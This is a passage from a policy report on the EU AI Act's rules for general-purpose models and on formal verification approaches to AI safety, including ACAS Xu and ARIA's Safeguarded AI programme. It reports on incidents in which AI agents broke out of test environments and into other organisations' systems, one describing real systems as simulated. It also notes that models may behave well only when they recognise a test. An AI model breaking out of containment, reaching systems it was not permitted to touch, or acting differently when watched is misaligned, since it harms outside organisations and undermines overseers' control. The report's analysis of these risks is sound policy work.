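The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The company first writes a framework with measurable limits on risk. Before releasing or substantially updating a model, it describes how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. If a risk exceeds its limit, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. It should release the model only when every risk is within its limit.

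Outside evaluators must test the model too. A company can skip outside testing if it shows that the model is similar in safety to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. After release, it continues to monitor the model and report incidents.

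OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign as of January 2026.

Companies still choose their own limits, as they do under NIST's framework, but must write them down in advance. The requirement for outside evaluators means an advanced chatbot model may get more independent scrutiny than a recruitment program that assesses people directly.

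Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during tests, and the AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

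Lawyers who think the tests fall outside the Act can point to that plain wording and to the lawmakers' stated reasons. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the Act should respect freedom of science, and extends the exemption to research and testing aimed at making a product. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, so on this reading the Act never applied to the model.

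There are also arguments that the Act does not exempt all development. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If all development were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect there. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter made a similar argument, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

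The exemption also ends when a company puts a model on the market. A small share of the agents in OpenAI's incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. If that model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not easily describe a later test of it as pre-release testing. This argument does not apply to the internal model that ran most of the agents.

Another argument is that internal use can bring an AI system under the Act. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's own use, so a company whose staff rely on an unreleased agent for daily work may have gone beyond research. But the definition covers use in the EU for the system's intended purpose, so it would be difficult to apply to an American company that runs a hacking test in the United States.

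Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents affected real organisations. However, the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory, such as trying a recruitment program on real applicants. An agent that escapes from a simulated exercise does not fit that description well.

The exemption probably covers the testing of a model that a company has never released or put into service. The Commission has a better case if it focuses on the models OpenAI and Anthropic already sell, and asks whether the companies' risk assessments considered how they develop and test such models. Even if that works, it is an awkward way to regulate the stage at which these faults arose. A company that tested dangerous agents but sold nothing in Europe would remain outside the Act, though other laws, such as those on hacking and data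 protection, could still apply.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap fairly easily by keeping the research exemption but requiring companies to report any test in which a model reaches an outside system without permission. This reporting duty would not restrict what scientists may study. It should apply to large developers first, because *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that the existing exemptions do not cover all of their work.

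### The Commission's inquiries

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

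Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether test environments could keep a model from breaking out. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

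On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. A formal investigation could produce the first official interpretation of the research exemption, although a court might later disagree.

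### Cost, standards, staff and updates

Companies complain that compliance is expensive, particularly for small firms. Much of the cost is the same however many customers a provider has. If the recruitment provider spends €200,000 on compliance, that comes to €4,000 for each of its 50 customers, but a competitor with five customers would have to recover €40,000 from each. To reduce this disadvantage, the Act includes simpler requirements for small companies, and the 2026 amendment extended some of its support to somewhat larger ones. The complaint is more persuasive about paperwork than about testing, because a provider that saves money by not testing its program for discrimination could cause applicants to be unfairly rejected.

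A second complaint is that companies do not know exactly what the law expects. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that work on standards and technical guidelines was progressing slowly. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider must work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means. The postponement gives companies more time but makes applicants wait 16 months longer for protection.

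The authorities may also lack the staff to enforce the rules. Before the Commission's new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen responded that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and that companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. The scientific panel adds 60 outside experts. This may be enough to question a few large companies about their documents, but probably not to search for incidents independently, given the number of transcripts Anthropic had to scan to check for its own. Oversight of recruitment systems falls mainly to national authorities, which many member states have had difficulty setting up.

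Outsiders also have little chance of following updates. A provider decides whether its own change is substantial, and the people whose applications its system ranks may never learn that anything changed. For general-purpose models, the code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety reports only in limited circumstances. Regulators can demand the technical documentation and reconstruct what happened, which helps after a complaint, but someone first has to suspect that an update caused the harm. A short public record of significant changes would make that connection much easier to notice, and would reveal few trade secrets if it gave only the date, the purpose and the tests the company repeated.

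### Evidence of effect

The high-risk duties have not started, so there is no evidence yet on whether they protect people. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, yet their agents still broke into other organisations' systems during that year. The break-ins are only weak evidence against the code, because its main checks come before release and the companies may have considered internal tests exempt.

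The enforcement powers let the AI Office follow up with formal requests when it found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate. It is unknown whether this has made any model safer.

The postponement gives researchers until December 2027 to record how often recruitment systems reject equally qualified applicants from different groups. They can repeat the measurements after the duties begin. Comparing the results with those for similar systems outside the EU would help separate the law's effect from general improvements in the technology.

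## The alternative: proving a system safe in advance

Under the AI Act and most of the safeguards described so far, somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can correct it. Some researchers instead want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. The most ambitious version of this proposal would replace many imperfect checks with a single guarantee.

### The case for a single guarantee

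Monitoring usually finds harm after it has begun, as in the earlier example of a faulty medical update. Organisations also neglect their own safety procedures, as Cruise did when its employees abandoned their plan for serious incidents. A manager who is eager to launch can overrule an uneasy tester, but can't make a proof-checking program accept an invalid proof.

The most serious argument for proving safety in advance concerns AI systems far more capable than today's, which some researchers fear could permanently take control away from people. A lifecycle approach relies on learning from failures, but people who had permanently lost control could not apply the lesson. Testing may not give enough warning either. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, point out that a system might behave well only because it recognises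 the test.

Even honestly run tests are weak evidence about rare failures. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass that test about 37% of the time. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

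Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for calculating safety in advance, although inspectors still check modern bridges.

The earlier arithmetic of layers supports the argument for a single safeguard, provided somebody can build one that is strong enough.

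### How guaranteed safe AI would work

Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification in every situation the world model allows. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

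For a driverless car, the world model would cover the brakes, the road, the weather and other people. It could allow for any pedestrian movement up to running speed, so it would not have to predict what a pedestrian will do. The verifier would then have to show that the car avoids the pedestrian in every case. The more movements the model allows, the more slowly the car may have to drive.

The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. The weakest verifier is a set of improvised tests, and the strongest produces a proof short enough for a person to check. Nobody knows how to write the most ambitious specification, which would cover everything people might want in every context.

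A successful proof would establish that the system meets its specification in every situation the model allows. There can be infinitely many such situations, so testing cannot cover them all. But the proof would not establish that the model is accurate, that the specification captures what people want, or that the system in use is the one the verifier checked. If the model of San Francisco's streets had left out the possibility of another car throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, a valid proof would not have covered the Cruise crash.

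Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an uncertain model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues.

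### A worked example: ACAS Xu

Engineers have already proved some properties of small neural networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice is either "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table that took more than two gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. Researchers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks needing less than three megabytes in total. Earlier certification methods included testing in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every input, because the networks accept any value within a continuous range.

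Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network calculates a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 "ReLU" nodes between its inputs and outputs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

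*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves properties of networks built from ReLU nodes, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and two such nodes. One node receives x, the other receives −x, and the network's output is the first node's value minus the second's. When x is between 0 and 1, the first node gives x and the second gives zero, so the output is x. This proves that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

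A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off nodes. The Reluplex program avoids checking nearly all of them by considering a node's two cases separately only when it has to. Often, after it had done this for about 10% of the nodes, each of the rest could be in only one state.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. If there is none, the property holds throughout the input region.

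| Property | Input region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | Intruder distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks; out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Similar to the above | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Intruder directly ahead (two variants) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
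| The advice is "strong right" | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested |
| The advice is never a strong turn | Large vertical separation | Out of time on the one network tested |
| The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Large vertical separation, after earlier advice of "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

The last result exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. The 35 failures in the second row came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. People later decided that this tendency was acceptable, so the specification needed correcting instead.

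Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice, but they did not prove that two aircraft following it would miss each other. That would have required a model of how aircraft move. Reluplex also rounded numbers during its calculations, so its results fell slightly short of a full mathematical guarantee.

### What verification tools can handle

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which seven tools completed the evaluation on up to 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, were among the smaller entries, and the largest was an image classifier with 138 million. The classifier's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved all the problems about it. The organisers still describe neural network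 verification as an open problem.

In many of the contest's problems, the task is to determine whether a small change to an image could change the label that a network gives it. A proof that no such change exists does not show that the label is correct. Two of the networks in the contest were transformers, the design behind most chatbots. The team that proposed them kept them small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

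Verifiers can contain errors too. Under one scoring rule, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The large penalty is sensible because a wrong answer could certify an unsafe network as safe.

Work on small networks continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. It still cites ACAS Xu as the sign that the technique could work on real systems.

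A large language model can have thousands of times as many parameters as the biggest network in the contest. Even if a tool could handle that size, someone would still have to express "does not give harmful advice" as a condition on numbers. For ACAS Xu this was easy, because the network can give only five pieces of advice.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author. It originally aimed to build support for "gatekeepers", which would let a powerful AI system act only after verifying that its output met a safety specification. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first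 AI* (2025).

The plan has since changed. In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its new director, Ammann, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

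According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight new projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. This is a retreat from the aim of guaranteeing what a powerful AI does in the world, but a sensible one, because the rules that software follows are much easier to write down than those of a hospital or a city street.

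The cybersecurity projects combine proofs with adversarial testing. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out a plan for eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and in the last week the builders review the results and choose the next target. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use.

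The call for proposals also leaves out deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers, and setting up a system incorrectly. It cites an estimate that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proofs about software could prevent. In the summer's break-ins, a proof about OpenAI's package service might have ruled out the flaw that its agents exploited, but correct software would not have closed the connection that people left open for Claude.

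### What cheaper proofs change

Proving properties of software used to take an enormous amount of work. ARIA's call for proposals gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

AI is quickly reducing the effort this takes. The call describes a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which ordinary language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. By late 2026, AI systems were also producing machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. A small, separate program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it.

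This answers one of the oldest objections to the approach, that formal proof takes too much expert labour. However, the benchmark tasks came with specifications already written. Mathematical conjectures are also stated exactly from the start, and whether they are true does not depend on events in the world, such as those in a hospital.

Suppose a software project needs 27 person-years for the proof and three for the specification. If AI cuts the work on the proof by a factor of 100 but doesn't reduce the work on the specification, the total falls from 30 person-years to about 3.3, and the specification makes up more than 90% of what remains. Ammann expects human attention to shift in this way, towards specifications and assumptions.

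Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. A person would still have to judge the results, because a bad specification can be very easy to satisfy. For example, a chatbot that never answers satisfies the rule "never give harmful advice".

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

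Critics mainly object to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very difficult to obtain. Proving that a drug-dosing system never harms a patient, for instance, would require facts about that patient's body that no doctor has measured. Dickson concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

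Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, goes further in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal has "just moved" the safety problem "around a bit" without solving it, since developers must now convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time directly identifying what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, describes Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms as the most substantive the co-author knows of.

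The 2024 paper already contained several replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. It can also allow for many possible human actions without predicting which one will happen. Every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets outsiders see and challenge them. This last reply answers Hatfield-Dodds well, because it is useful to move a problem where people can inspect it.

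In another, weaker reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But an attacker can succeed with one working plan, so a verifier has to cover them all. An AI system can also do harm without understanding its situation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

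The proponents' case is stronger for narrow uses. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and machines that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens. Proofs about these require only small models of the world, and each would be valuable even if nobody ever proved a general-purpose AI system safe.

Engineers could prove the narrow claim that the DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list, whatever an attacker types. They could not prove in the same way that the list is complete, because which sequences are dangerous depends on biology. Biologists would have to keep updating the list, but the machine could still block known threats much more reliably than a filter that works most of the time.

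On present evidence, the critics are right that chatbots and general-purpose agents cannot be proved safe in advance, because their effects depend on how millions of people respond to them. Proof appears feasible for well-defined components, as its proponents argue, including some of the sandboxes and access controls used to contain those agents. Dalrymple and colleagues, the leading advocates of proof, recommend combining it with other methods as defence in depth.

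### The work that remains after a proof

Suppose engineers eventually prove that aircraft following ACAS Xu's advice will not collide, given a model of the aircraft and their sensors. An airline then has to make sure that the network on each aircraft is the one the proof covers. Ammann raises this problem for verified products in general, since a regulator or customer who did not produce the proof needs a reason to believe that it applies to the actual system.

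The assumptions also need checking during flights. If a sensor becomes less accurate than the model allows, or a new drone turns faster than any aircraft in the model, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the real situation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because switching off a controller mid-journey can be dangerous. The backup also needs careful verification, because it can do harm too, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did.

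A proof about one network does not cover a retrained version, so someone has to run the verifier again after each change. Reluplex took less than three hours per network, on average, to prove the first property in the table for 41 networks. Proof could help a lifecycle approach most by providing an automatic check of that kind before each update, which would be much stronger than repeating a fixed set of tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost per system to fall because developers can reuse the specifications and tools, although reusing an old specification is safe only if somebody checks that it still fits.

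Finally, somebody has to decide what the specification should require. Dalrymple and colleagues say the public should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. A written specification would make this easier than a secret testing process would, because regulators and affected people could see what a developer had promised. Ammann's programme includes research on how people who disagree about risk could agree on a specification.

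Agreement may be hard to reach. Amsterdam could have specified that its welfare model must wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at nearly equal rates, and a verifier might have proved that it would, for a given model of the applicants. The city would still have had to choose between that measure of fairness and making flags equally reliable for both groups, and the proof would not have addressed the Participation Council's objections to the project itself.
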